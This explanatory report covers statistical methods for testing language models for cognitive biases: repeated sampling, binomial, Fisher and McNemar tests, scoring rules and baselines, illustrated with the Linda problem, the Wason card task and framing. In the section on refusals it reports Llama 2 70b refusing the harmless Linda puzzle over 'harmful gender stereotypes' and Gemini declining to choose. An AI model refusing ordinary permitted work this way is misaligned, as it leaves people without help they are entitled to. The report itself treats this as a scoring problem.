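# Using repeated sampling and binomial tests to decide whether a language model reliably shows a cognitive bias

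## What the method tests and the statistics it needs

A cognitive bias is a systematic error of judgment. People who show one depart from a rule of logic, probability or choice, mostly in the same direction, so psychologists can predict the mistake. Researchers now test large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for the same mistakes by giving them the puzzles that reveal these biases in people. A model can answer a puzzle correctly and then get it wrong when given exactly the same text a minute later, so researchers repeat the question many times and count the wrong answers. They then use a binomial test to work out how easily chance alone could have produced that count. The test is simple to calculate, but deciding what follows from the result is harder.

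### The Linda problem

*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) describes a woman named Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. As a student she studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. In the best-known version of the puzzle, the reader has to say whether it is more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller who is also active in the feminist movement.

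The second option is a conjunction, two claims joined by "and", and the first option is one of its two parts, or conjuncts. Probability theory settles the question without any facts about Linda. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the conjunction can never be the more probable of the two:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 women who fit Linda's description work as bank tellers. Even if 48 of those 50 are active feminists, there are still fewer feminist bank tellers than bank tellers. Yet 85 percent of Tversky and Kahneman's respondents picked the conjunction, "bank teller and active feminist", as Charness, Karni and Levin (2010) report. The usual explanation is that people judge by resemblance. The description sounds like a feminist and not like a bank teller, so adding "feminist" makes the statement fit Linda better, even though it also makes it less likely to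 be true. If the first option reads "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", the share of wrong answers drops to 57 percent, still a majority.

The puzzle exists in several formats, and only some suit a method that counts errors. In the version that Rapaport (2007) reproduces in *Introduction to Cognitive Science*, the reader ranks eight statements about Linda from most to least probable, with the two critical ones placed among fillers such as "Linda is an insurance salesperson". *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of answers from more than 2,000 people, used a rating format. On a scale from 1 to 6, some respondents rated how probable it was that Linda is a bank teller, and others how probable it was that she is a feminist bank teller. The averages were 2.43 and 3.38, and a second wave gave nearly the same gap. This clearly replicates the human effect, but the error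 appears only in the comparison between groups. Nobody rated both critical statements, so no individual made an identifiable mistake. In the two-option format, each answer is right or wrong on its own and the wrong answer is the one the bias predicts, which makes this format a natural starting point for counting errors.

### Why one answer settles little

At each step in writing an answer, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the software then picks one, usually with some randomness controlled by a setting called temperature. Two runs of the same prompt can therefore differ at an early word and end in different answers. Setting the randomness to its minimum may not prevent this. *From General Reasoning to Domain Expertise* (2025) found that ChatGPT-4 and other models frequently gave different answers to identical questions, even without variation in temperature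 or sampling. Throughout, a prompt means one exact text, including the order of the answer options, and a response means one answer to it in a fresh conversation.

Suri, Slater and colleagues (2023), in *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?*, saw this variation with a problem similar to the Linda problem. They had planned to use the Linda problem itself, but ChatGPT began to answer it correctly the day after Suri posted about its mistake on social media. Their substitute described a woman with long hair and a colorful coat, reading in the corner of a café, and offered two options: she is an artist, or she is an artist who likes to read. They gave ChatGPT this prompt 20 times, each time in a new chat. It picked the conjunction 18 times, picked the correct option once, and declined to choose once. Of 20 human participants, 10 picked the conjunction.

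Someone who had tried the café prompt only once could easily have drawn the one correct response and concluded that ChatGPT respects the conjunction rule. A researcher wants to know the error rate, the probability that a new response to this prompt, under the same settings, is wrong. A single response is weak evidence of that rate. If the rate is 0.9, one try in ten will still come out right, and if it is 0.5, the same as a coin flip, half of all single tries will look like the bias. In *A Monte-Carlo Sampling Framework For Reliable Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Wadi and Fredette (2025) point out that testers of language models commonly score one sample per question and so ignore how much the responses vary. They recommend repeated sampling, and when they applied it to cognitive biases they found significant effects in several models.

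### From a count to a p-value

Suppose a researcher gives a model the same two-option prompt ten times and gets nine wrong answers. A fair coin can also land heads in nine of ten flips, so before concluding that the model is biased, the researcher needs to know how often that happens.

The binomial distribution supplies the answer. It gives the probability of each possible count when someone repeats a trial with two outcomes a fixed number of times, provided that the outcome of one trial does not influence another and the underlying probability stays the same throughout. If each response is wrong with probability q, the probability of exactly k wrong responses out of n is

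P(k wrong) = C(n, k) × q^k × (1 − q)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n responses are the wrong ones.

The formula needs a value for q, the true error rate, which is unknown. We therefore assume a value, called the baseline, and see how badly the data fit it. The assumption that q equals the baseline is the null hypothesis. For two options, the obvious baseline is 0.5, because random picking would produce the wrong answer half the time.

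When q is 0.5, the sum reduces to counting sequences. Ten responses, each right or wrong, can form 2^10 = 1,024 different sequences, and random picking makes all of them equally likely. One sequence has ten wrong responses, and ten sequences have nine, because the single right response can fall in any of ten places. So the chance of nine or more wrong responses is 11/1,024, or about 0.011. Nine or more *right* responses would be equally unlikely under random picking, and a researcher testing for a departure in either direction has to count those sequences too. That doubles the probability to 22/1,024, or about 0.021.

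This number is the two-sided p-value, the probability of getting a count at least as far from the expected count as the one observed if the null hypothesis were true. Researchers compare it with a significance level they choose beforehand, usually 0.05. Since 0.021 is below 0.05, they reject the hypothesis that the model was picking at random. Eight wrong responses out of ten would not have been enough, because the two-sided p-value would be 0.109. With a single response, the two-sided p-value against a baseline of 0.5 is always 1, so one response could never be enough.

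The p-value of 0.021 is calculated by assuming that the model picks at random, so it is not the probability that the model is unbiased. It also doesn't measure how strong the tendency is. Nine wrong answers out of ten are compatible, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, with any error rate from about 0.56, only slightly worse than a coin flip, to above 0.99, where the model is almost always wrong. Ten responses can therefore be fairly convincing evidence that the model isn't picking at random, but they are too few to estimate its error rate precisely.

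### The procedure in five steps

The test is the middle of a longer procedure.

1. Choose a prompt, decide which answer counts as the biased one, and fix the baseline against which to test the count.
2. Put the identical text to the model a set number of times, each time in a fresh conversation and under the same settings, and record every response.
3. Count the wrong responses and compute the p-value with an exact binomial test, which adds up binomial probabilities directly, as in the example above, rather than approximating them.
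4. Sort the prompt into one of three classes. It is *right* if the model gave significantly more correct answers than the baseline, *wrong* if it gave significantly fewer, and *inconclusive* if neither holds.
5. Repeat the exercise with other prompts that pose the same problem, and judge from the whole set whether the model has the bias or merely stumbles over one text.

The prompt with nine wrong responses out of ten would go into the class "wrong".

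No published study seems to apply this full three-way rule to cognitive biases. The procedure combines practices from separate pieces of work. Its nearest relative is probably the scoring scheme of *CogArena* (2026), a benchmark that runs AI agents through interactive behavioral experiments. For each pattern of behavior that the experimenters expect, an agent scores 1 if a test finds the pattern at p < 0.05, 0.5 if the result leans the expected way without reaching significance, and 0 otherwise. Patterns that consist of a simple proportion, such as accuracy above chance, are tested with an exact binomial test. Because the tests are one-sided, a score of 0 can mean either that an agent fell just short of chance or that it did the opposite of what was expected nearly every time. Under the three-way rule, the first result would be inconclusive and the second wrong.

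*Belief Without Behavior* (2026) tests for departures from chance in both directions. It examines whether models that handle images and text can turn beliefs about other agents into coordinated action. The study ran 50 trials for each combination of model and condition and applied a two-sided binomial test against 0.5. It counted results well above 0.5 as systematic conformance to the theory's predictions and results well below 0.5 as systematic non-conformance, which it distinguishes from random behavior. This is essentially the same contrast as the one between right and wrong prompts, but applied to whole experimental conditions.

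For the habit of passing a verdict on each individual question one has to leave bias research altogether. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, wanted to find exam questions that a model can answer without reading the question. The material was 11,990 four-option items from Ukraine's examination for judges. Ovcharov showed a model only the options, eight times per item in shuffled order, and threw out every item on which it hit the correct option five times or more. Random picking would do that with probability 0.027. The model got 1,419 items right on all eight attempts, where chance predicts 0.2 such items, so even eight trials can be plenty when the effect is strong. But the rule looks at the upper tail only. A clean item has a 10 percent chance of producing no hits in eight attempts, and Ovcharov therefore declined to read anything into low counts on single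 items. (Strictly, each shuffle also makes a new prompt in the sense used above, so those eight trials mix repetition with rewording.)

### Two designs behind the same test

In papers on model biases, "binomial test" can refer to two different experiments. The trials are repeated responses to one prompt in the five-step procedure, but in much of the literature they are different items, each of which the model answers once.

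*Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (Hagendorff and Fabi, 2023) is the clearest example of the item design. (The later journal version adds Kosinski as an author.) Hagendorff and Fabi used the cognitive reflection test, a set of short problems with a tempting wrong answer. In the classic one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Most people want to say that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Research assistants wrote 50 new variants of each of three problem types, plus 50 "semantic illusions", which are questions with a false premise, such as where on their bodies whales have their gills. Each model received the 200 items as separate prompts, with the temperature at or very near zero so that it would pick the most likely word at every step. Hagendorff and Fabi then sorted the answers into correct,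 intuitive but wrong, and atypical.

GPT-3's text-davinci-003, an older model, gave the intuitive but wrong answer to 86.7 percent of the 150 reflection problems. Across all 200 items it got 10.5 percent right, compared with 79.5 percent for ChatGPT and 97 percent for GPT-4. Hagendorff and Fabi used two-sample binomial tests to compare such proportions, for example text-davinci-003's 21 correct answers out of 200 with ChatGPT's 159. The null hypothesis is that both models have the same underlying rate, so the test uses no fixed baseline such as 0.5.

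The two designs measure different things, so neither can replace the other. Text-davinci-003 gave the intuitive answer to 130 of the 150 reflection problems. A model with an 87 percent chance of erring on each problem would produce about that count, but so would a model that always errs on 130 of the problems and never on the other 20. Researchers cannot distinguish these cases from one answer per problem, but could do so quickly by repeating each prompt. Testing 150 different problems does give some idea of how far the error extends, which repeating a single prompt cannot do.

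Repeating the same prompt many times can be badly misleading if no other prompts are tested. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a model that returns structured choices and probabilities instead of text, on an original and an edited version of a conjunction problem. Both versions offered a choice between a person having some occupation and the same person having that occupation and belonging to an activist group. Jev chose correctly in all 500 responses to the original and wrongly in all 500 responses to the edited version. Either result alone would look like overwhelming evidence about Jev and the conjunction rule, but the two support opposite conclusions. Imperatrice and colleagues caution that repeated calls describe variation on those specific prompts, not performance on the wider population of problems.

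The item design has its own weakness because it assumes that the questions are independent. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tests whether interventions on a model shift its answers in a predicted direction. Each question contributes one yes-or-no outcome, and a one-sided exact binomial test checks whether more than half of the questions come out as predicted. But several questions can come from the same scenario, so ten questions about one story may provide fewer than ten independent pieces of evidence. The paper acknowledges that its p-values don't account for this.

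### How many repetitions researchers use

Studies differ widely in how many responses they collect per prompt. Several from 2024 collected ten. In one paper, Suri and colleagues collected 11 responses for each version of a question about a medicine's effectiveness, 20 for the café prompt, and 30 for each condition of an experiment on anchoring, the influence of an irrelevant number on a later estimate. Imperatrice and colleagues collected 250 responses for each order of the answer options.

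Dgani, Geva and Goldstein (2026), in *Just Be Human*, included only biases for which an earlier dataset, by Geva and colleagues (2025), held at least 200 model responses per condition. They needed enough responses to train a classifier that uses answers to cognitive-bias questions to detect language models posing as human survey respondents. The classifier never labels an answer as biased or unbiased, so the minimum of 200 does not indicate how many responses a binomial test requires.

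*A Warning for AI Biases at Work*, a study from the Wharton School at the University of Pennsylvania, is at the top end for sample size, with 40,000 trials in total. It ran six preregistered experiments on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with 1,000 responses per condition at a temperature of 1. It used the Linda problem to test judgment by resemblance. GPT-4 gave the biased answer in 98.7 percent of cases and the older GPT-3.5 in only 8.5 percent, so a more capable model is not necessarily less biased. Ten responses per model would have been enough to reveal a gap that wide, but a thousand make it possible to detect small departures from chance. On a two-option prompt, a model needs at least nine wrong responses out of ten to be significantly worse than chance at the 0.05 level, but only 532 out of 1,000, and few people would call a 53 percent error rate reliable bias.

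## Defining the biased answer and choosing the baseline

A binomial test requires each trial to have one of two outcomes, but a language model responds in free text. It may name an option, explain the choice, contradict its own explanation or decline to answer. So before counting responses, the researcher needs a written rule for classifying each one as biased or not.

The scoring rule can record whether a response is correct or whether it is the biased answer, meaning the specific mistake that the bias predicts. On a two-option prompt such as the Linda problem, the choice makes no difference because the only wrong answer is the biased one. With more options or free text, a model can make other mistakes, so it can be wrong nearly every time without showing the bias.

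### Most wrong answers were not the biased answer

The clearest evidence for this comes from *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models*, in which Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024) gave 12 tasks from the psychology of reasoning to seven models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's Bard, Anthropic's Claude 2 and three sizes of Meta's Llama 2. They collected their chatbot responses in August and September 2023. Much stronger models have since replaced all seven, but the scoring scheme is still worth copying.

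They gave each task to each model ten times and judged whether each response's final answer was correct and whether the response was "human-like". A response counted as human-like if it gave either a correct answer with sound reasoning or the wrong answer that people typically give.

Reconstructing the counts from the published proportions gives 419 wrong answers in 840 responses, of which only 80 matched the bias that the task was designed to reveal. Counting every wrong answer as biased would therefore have misclassified about four-fifths of them. GPT-3.5 made the largest number of human-like errors, 26 in 120 responses, but it also made 53 other errors, including calculation slips, illogical arguments, and responses that reasoned correctly but then stated the wrong answer.

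(The human-like score is not a measure of bias either. GPT-4 had the highest one, 73.3 percent, mainly because it was so often right for good reasons.)

Scoring only the final answer also loses information about the reasoning. In the high school problem, 65 percent of students in program A and 45 percent in program B are boys, and a randomly chosen class is 55 percent boys. Program B is the better guess, by a very small margin that depends on how much class proportions vary. GPT-4 and Claude 2 each chose the correct program in all ten responses, but Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi did not find sound reasoning in any of the 20. A binomial test on the final answers would classify both models as correct on this problem. Conversely, in one response to a puzzle about which of four letters a postal worker must turn over, Bard correctly explained that two letters needed checking but gave only one of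 them as its answer.

Scoring the final answer is the sensible default, because two scorers will usually agree on it and judging the quality of an explanation is much harder. But the researcher should keep the full text, because ten correct answers should be interpreted differently if all ten explanations are nonsense.

### Rational, human-like or neither

*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler scheme with three categories. A response is *rational* if it fits the standard economic theory of choice and belief, *human-like* if it is irrational in the way most human participants were, and *other* if it is neither. "Human-like" covers only errors here, so it is narrower than in the 2024 study. It corresponds to what this report calls the biased answer. The main analysis used 16 questions, with 100 responses per question from each of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus,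 Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B.

Few questions produced many "other" responses, but the category mattered a lot for those that did. One question offers a choice between $5 for certain and a one-in-a-thousand chance of $5,000, and then the same choice with losses instead of gains. People tend to gamble on the gain and accept the certain loss, which is roughly why the same person may buy both lottery tickets and insurance. Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave neither the rational pair of choices nor the human pair in any of their 100 responses. On a question about base-rate neglect, the habit of ignoring how common something is, Claude 3 Opus gave no rational responses, 10 human-like ones and 90 others.

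If a researcher counts only correct answers, all three results look like complete failures, and the researcher could conclude from 0 out of 100 that Claude 3 Opus shows base-rate neglect. The second count, of biased answers, shows that nine in ten failures were something else. Researchers should therefore run both counts whenever a prompt has more than two possible answers, and name a bias only if the biased answer is itself common.

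### Refusals and unreadable answers

Some responses contain no answer to score. In Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi's 2024 study, Llama 2 70b gave no answer in 50 of its 120 responses. None of its ten responses to the Linda problem was correct or human-like, and in the one printed as an example, the model refuses to answer because of "harmful gender stereotypes" in the question. If refusals count as wrong, the model scores 0 out of 10, the same as a model that commits the conjunction fallacy every time.

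*Meaningless is better* (Chadimová, Jurášek and Kliegr, 2024) counted refusals as wrong answers when it tested four models on the café problem from Suri and colleagues. Gemini picked the conjunction once in 20 attempts and chose neither option in the other 19, often citing a lack of information. The paper counted all 20 responses as wrong.

Depending on the counts, the way a researcher treats refusals can change the conclusion. Suppose a model gives the biased answer eight times and refuses twice. Leaving out the refusals gives eight out of eight, with a two-sided p-value of 0.008 against a baseline of one half. Counting them as unbiased responses gives eight out of ten and a p-value of 0.109. The prompt would be classified as wrong under the first rule and inconclusive under the second, so the researcher has to choose a rule before looking at the data.

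The most defensible choice is probably to leave refusals out of the test, report how many there were, and then repeat the test twice, once counting them all as correct and once counting them all as biased. If the model's classification stays the same in both repeats, the refusals don't affect the conclusion. If it changes, the result is inconclusive. Repeating the prompt until the model has given ten usable answers has the same effect as leaving refusals out, because both methods estimate the error rate only among responses in which the model answers.

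Unreadable answers, such as a response that endorses both options or breaks off halfway, can go through the same check. Researchers can prevent many of them by prescribing a format. Bini and colleagues told the models to fill in a template with a choice, a confidence level between 0 and 1, an explanation of under 50 words, and a label for whether the reasoning was more intuitive or more analytical. A program can read such responses without human judgment. But the template is part of the prompt, and a model that has to say whether it reasoned analytically may well answer differently from one that only has to choose. The measured error rate therefore depends on both the question and the template.

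Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi made a similar trade-off when they removed the default system prompt from the two smaller Llama models. The models had refused most tasks under this prompt, a standing instruction to be safe and unbiased. Removing it produced answers, but from a non-default setup.

### Chance, normative and human baselines

Once each response is coded as a yes or a no, the researcher has to choose a baseline. The three natural candidates can lead to opposite conclusions from the same data.

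**The chance baseline** is the rate at which random picking would give a particular answer. Calculating it requires only a list of the possible answers, not data about people or an opinion about how good a model ought to be. The baseline depends on which outcome is counted. The 2024 version of the Linda problem asks for a ranking of three statements: that Linda is a bank clerk, that she is a feminist, and that she is both. There are six possible orders. The conjunction correctly comes last in two of them, so random ranking is correct one time in three. But the conjunction ranks above "bank clerk" in three of the six, so the baseline for that error is one half. Questions that ask for a number may have no chance baseline at all. One of the 2024 tasks asks for the percentage probability that a friend with a positive HIV test is infected, and there is no obvious way to pick a percentage at random.

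The main argument against the chance baseline is that hardly anyone believes the model picks at random. Rejecting that hypothesis still leaves many other possible explanations, including a simple preference for whichever option comes first.

A 50 percent baseline often matches chance, but not always. Bini and colleagues tested whether rational responses made up more than half of the total, and separately whether human-like responses did. For a question with two linked choices, random picking would produce any given pair only a quarter of the time, so their 50 percent baseline is a majority standard, and a fairly demanding one. On anchoring, Claude 3 Opus gave 57 human-like responses and 43 rational ones. The p-value for a human-like majority was 0.097, so the data didn't establish a majority for either type of response.

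**The normative baseline** is the rate at which a reasoner who follows the relevant rule would give the biased answer. For the conjunction fallacy, that rate is zero. This baseline fits the definition of a bias as a departure from a rule, although psychologists sometimes dispute what the rule requires. But an error rate of exactly zero is useless as a null hypothesis, because it makes errors impossible, so a single error in 10,000 responses rejects it with a p-value of 0.

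The researcher therefore has to name a tolerable error rate, such as 5 percent. At that rate, the probability of at least two errors in ten responses is 0.086, and the probability of at least three is 0.012. If the test requires a tail probability of at most 0.025, it takes three errors in ten responses to show that the true rate is above 5 percent, and 72 correct responses in a row to show that it is below. The weak point is the choice of 5 percent, which has to come from the model's intended use because neither logic nor statistics can supply it. A rate that is tolerable in a tool that suggests film titles would be alarming in one that reads medical tests.

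**The human baseline** is the rate at which people give the biased answer. It suits anyone who wants to know whether a model is more biased than the people it might replace or advise. But on some of these tasks, a model can be wrong most of the time and still match people. Lab News' *Like humans, LLMs are irrational but in different ways*, an article about the 2024 study, reports that only 14 percent of people solve the Linda problem and 16 percent solve the Wason card task. The human rate also varies with the group tested and with the wording, as the clarified version of the Linda problem showed.

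A comparison with people needs a two-sample test, because a human rate is estimated from a sample and has its own error, whereas a chance baseline of one half is exact. In the café problem, 18 of ChatGPT's 20 responses and 10 of the 20 human responses were conjunctions. A one-sample binomial test that treats the human rate as exactly one half gives a two-sided p-value of 0.0004. Fisher's exact test, which allows for the uncertainty in both samples, gives 0.014. The difference is still significant, but the p-value from the one-sample test is more than 30 times smaller.

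### One card task, three verdicts

In the Wason card task, which the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s, four cards on a table show E, K, 4 and 7. The task is to choose which cards you must turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7, because an odd number behind the E or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. The 4 is irrelevant, because the rule doesn't say what must be behind an even number. People who fail usually choose E and 4, or E alone. Psychologists often describe this as confirmation bias, a preference for evidence that could support a rule over evidence that could refute it.

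The table gives Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi's results for the classic version, with ten responses per model. Each of the last three columns classifies the prompts by comparing the number of correct answers with a different baseline: a 95 percent success rate (the normative standard with 5 percent tolerated error), one half, and 1/16. A prompt counts as right or wrong if the probability in the relevant tail is at most 0.025.

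| Model | Correct | Human-like errors | Other failures | Against 95% | Against 1/2 | Against 1/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9 | 1 | 0 | inconclusive | right | right |
| Claude 2 | 6 | 3 or 4 | 0 or 1 | wrong | inconclusive | right |
| Llama 2 7b | 2 | 0 | 8 | wrong | inconclusive | inconclusive |
| Llama 2 13b | 2 | 0 | 8 | wrong | inconclusive | inconclusive |
| Llama 2 70b | 1 | 0 | 9 | wrong | wrong | inconclusive |
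| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 6 | 4 | wrong | wrong | inconclusive |
| Bard | 0 | 10 | 0 | wrong | wrong | inconclusive |

Claude 2 receives all three verdicts for the same six correct answers.

The 1/16 is the chance baseline. Someone who decides at random whether to turn over each card can end up with any of 2^4 = 16 selections, including none of the cards and all of them, and only one selection is correct. Random pickers almost always fail, so failure is hardly evidence against random picking. The probability of no correct answers in ten is

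(15/16)^10 ≈ 0.52

so GPT-3.5 and Bard did no worse than a random picker does about half the time. It would take 58 errors in a row to bring this probability below 0.025. On the other side, three correct answers out of ten would be enough to class the prompt as right, which is an odd label for a model that fails 70 percent of the time.

The same problem is milder for a multiple-choice question with four options and one correct answer. If the model guesses at random, ten errors in a row have a probability of 0.75^10 ≈ 0.056, which is too high to be significant. It takes 13 in a row to get below 0.025. In general, a run of failures is weaker evidence when the chance of success is lower.

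Counting the biased answer avoids this. If the two typical human selections, E and 4 or E alone, both count as biased, random picking produces a biased answer with probability 2/16, or 1/8. Ten random responses would rarely include many biased answers, so five would be enough evidence against random picking. GPT-3.5's six human-like errors have a probability of about 0.0005 under random picking, and Bard's ten are far less likely still. When a prompt has many possible answers, testing whether biased answers are unusually common is much better than testing whether correct ones are unusually rare.

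This second count also separates models that the first one groups together. When the first count is tested against one half, Bard, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70b all get the prompt wrong. But Bard made the typical human error in all ten responses, GPT-3.5 made it in six of ten, and Llama 2 70b never made it. Bard made no other human-like errors in the study. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi attribute Llama 2 70b's trouble with this task to comprehension. In their example, it took K for a vowel, which is a misreading of the card unrelated to confirmation bias.

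Using human performance as the baseline changes the result again. If 16 percent of people solve the task, ten people chosen at random will all fail with probability 0.17, so none of the three models did detectably worse than people.

Later models are much better at this kind of problem, though not uniformly. When Bini and colleagues used a selection task based on Wason's, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered rationally in all 100 responses, while Llama 3 70B gave 24 rational responses and 76 human-like ones. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* used a modified version and compared models with human control groups in three languages. ChatGPT-4o clearly outperformed people in English and Hebrew, but in Russian its accuracy was near chance and did not differ significantly from that of the human group. The Russian result is unremarkable against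 a human baseline but a failure against a normative one. The failure is surprising because the model could solve the same task in the other two languages.

### Biases that a single answer cannot reveal

Questions that test for some biases have no correct option to count. Framing, for example, is the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. In a question from Bini and colleagues, the model has received $1,000 and must choose between another $500 for certain and a coin flip for another $1,000. In a second scenario, it has received $2,000 and must choose between a certain loss of $500 and a coin flip that could lose it $1,000. In both scenarios, the certain option leaves the model with $1,500, and the coin flip leaves it with either $1,000 or $2,000. Preferring either option is reasonable, but it is inconsistent to take the certain amount in the first scenario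 and the coin flip in the second, as most people do.

The same problem arises with anchoring. If a model estimates a quantity at 40 percent after seeing an irrelevant high number, we can't tell from that estimate alone whether the number influenced it. We would also need to know what the model estimates after seeing a low number.

One solution, which Bini and colleagues used for framing, is to put both scenarios in the same prompt and score the pair of choices. Each response then yields a single yes or no, so the binomial test applies, with a chance baseline of 1/4 because there are four possible pairs. But a model that sees both scenarios together may notice that they match and answer consistently, which it might not do if it saw them separately. Telling it to treat them as separate can't guarantee that it will. Researchers also have to decide how to score a response that takes the coin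 flip in both scenarios. That response is consistent, but Bini and colleagues classify it as "other" and count only choosing the certain option both times as rational.

The alternative is to use two prompts in separate conversations and compare the rates. No individual response is biased, and the evidence lies entirely in the difference. Suppose that a model takes the gamble in 45 of 100 responses to the gain version and 60 of 100 responses to the loss version. Separate binomial tests against one half give two-sided p-values of 0.37 and 0.057, so neither count is significantly different from a coin flip. The right question is whether the two rates differ from *each other*. With samples of this size, a two-proportion test can answer it:

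z = (p₁ − p₂) / √( p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two observed shares, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of responses, and p is the share in both samples combined. For shares of 0.60 and 0.45, z is 2.12 and the two-sided p-value is 0.034. The model chooses differently in the two versions, even though neither share is remarkable alone. For anchoring, where the answers are numbers, the researcher can instead compare average estimates or count the estimates above a cutoff fixed in advance.

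The two-proportion test relies on an approximation that becomes poor when counts are small. Fisher's exact test works directly with the possible arrangements of the data, and Chadimová and colleagues used it on the café problem. To test whether the suggestive words caused the error, they replaced phrases such as "colorful coat" and "reading" with meaningless codes such as "a214s". Four models gave 80 responses to the original prompt, none of them correct. With the coded prompts, 13 of 40 responses were correct when the prompt included short neutral descriptions of the hidden words, and 14 of 40 were correct when it didn't.

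Fisher's test starts from the hypothesis that the wording makes no difference. In the first comparison there are 120 responses, of which 13 are correct. If wording is irrelevant, those 13 could have fallen anywhere among the 120. The probability that all of them land among the 40 coded responses is

C(40, 13) / C(120, 13) ≈ 0.00000014

or about one in seven million. The wording clearly mattered for this group of models.

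Including the descriptions affected the models differently. With them, GPT-4 was correct in all ten responses and Gemini in none. Without them, GPT-4 was correct once and Gemini all ten times. Llama 2 70B was never correct in either version, and GPT-3.5 was correct three times out of ten in both. The pooled totals, 13 with descriptions and 14 without, are nearly identical and hide the large, opposite changes in GPT-4 and Gemini. GPT-4's two conditions also differed in more than the use of codes, because Chadimová and colleagues removed an opening instruction from its coded prompts after it had sometimes stopped the model from responding. A comparison of two conditions can only show that something about them made a difference, so they should differ only in the feature under study.

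Here too, the result depends on how Gemini's refusals are counted. If they count as wrong, Gemini went from 0 correct out of 20 on the original prompt to 10 out of 10 without the descriptions, and Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.00000003. If they are left out, the original prompt has only one usable response, so the test compares 0 out of 1 with 10 out of 10 and the p-value is 0.09.

Both tests assume that the two sets of responses are independent, but many benchmarks consist of matched pairs, where each scenario appears once with a biasing cue and once without it. In *Is General-Purpose AI Reasoning Sensitive to Data-Induced Cognitive Biases?*, Sovrano, Dominici and colleagues (2025) created about 300 such pairs for each of eight biases, using dilemmas that a software engineer might bring to an AI system. They used AI models to write most of the pairs and translated both versions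 into Prolog, a programming language for logical rules. They kept a pair only if both programs reached the same decision in the same number of steps, so that the cue could not change which option was correct.

Their measure of bias is the share of pairs in which the model's decision changes. The average across models ranged from 5.9 percent for anchoring to 35.3 percent for hindsight bias, the tendency to judge a past decision by how things turned out. The figures depend heavily on which generator wrote the dilemmas. Every tested model changed its decision in more than 11 percent of the anchoring pairs written by a DeepSeek model, but in almost none of those from the other two generators.

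A model can change its answer even when the prompt stays the same, so a changed decision may not be an effect of the cue. If a model gives its usual answer 80 percent of the time, two independent responses to one prompt will disagree in 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32 percent of cases. Measuring sensitivity to bias by the share of changed decisions therefore includes this noise.

McNemar's test deals with the problem by using the direction of the changes. It excludes pairs in which the two decisions agree, then compares the number that changed from correct to biased with the number that changed from biased to correct. Random variation should produce about equal numbers of each, so the exact version of the test is a binomial test with a baseline of one half. Suppose 20 of 100 decisions change. If 16 move toward the biased answer and 4 move away from it, the two-sided p-value is 0.012, and the cue probably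 has an effect. If 10 move each way, the p-value is 1, even though 20 percent of the decisions still changed.

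## Collecting repeated responses to one prompt

Once the researcher has a scoring rule and a baseline, they collect responses in a way that fits the assumptions of the binomial formula: two possible outcomes per trial, a fixed number of trials, a constant error rate and independent trials.

The scoring rule sorts each response into one of the two outcomes a binomial test requires. Researchers can fix the number of trials in advance, but they often break this assumption by stopping as soon as a result looks significant. Whether the error rate stays constant and the trials stay independent depends on the model and the software around it.

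### Fresh conversations and what spoils them

Language models can come close to meeting both of these assumptions. A model's parameters don't change while it answers, and it has no access to earlier conversations unless the software adds them to the prompt. If every request contains the same text and uses the same settings, each response is a new draw from the same distribution. Psychologists can't get such draws by repeatedly asking one person, who would remember the question. In *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*, Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024) repeated a test about compass directions up to 30 times, sending each question in a separate request.

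Asking the same question ten times in one conversation differs from asking it in ten separate conversations, because the model sees its earlier answers and may repeat them. In the extreme case, it picks its first answer at random from one right and one wrong option, then copies it nine times. All ten answers would then be wrong half the time, whereas the binomial formula gives a probability of 1 in 1,024.

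A cache can have the same effect. Some research software saves responses so that repeated requests cost nothing, so sending a prompt ten times gives ten copies of one response. The prompt caching that model providers offer doesn't cause this problem, because it stores the processed prompt and the model still writes a new answer. A fixed random seed, the number that starts the random number generator, can also make repeated responses identical. The one model that Blackwell and colleagues ran on their own computer always gave the same results once they fixed the seed.

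The error rate can also change partway through collection. Providers sometimes replace a model without changing the name used to request it. On 8 October 2026, Google began automatically routing requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google, 2026). A researcher who collected ten responses on 7 October and ten more on 9 October would have tested two models under one name. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), the name "chat-latest" points to whichever model ChatGPT currently offers its subscribers, and OpenAI updated it on 7 October and 24 November.

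Settings can differ between responses in ways that are easy to miss. Anthropic's *Migration guide* describes an option that re-runs refused requests on another model. With this option on, the responses that replace refusals come from a different model. This is unlikely to affect the Linda problem, but it could affect dilemmas about software security, because Claude Opus 5 has safety filters for that subject. The choice of host can also matter slightly. Blackwell and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 Turbo 90 times through Microsoft's service and 90 times through OpenAI's. The average scores were 83.3 and 84.0 percent, a small but statistically significant difference.

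Copied answers aren't independent, which makes extreme counts too common and produces false positives. Mixing responses from models with different error rates tends to hide real biases instead. For example, if five responses come from a model that always errs and five from one that never does, there are always five errors in ten responses, and the result is inconclusive.

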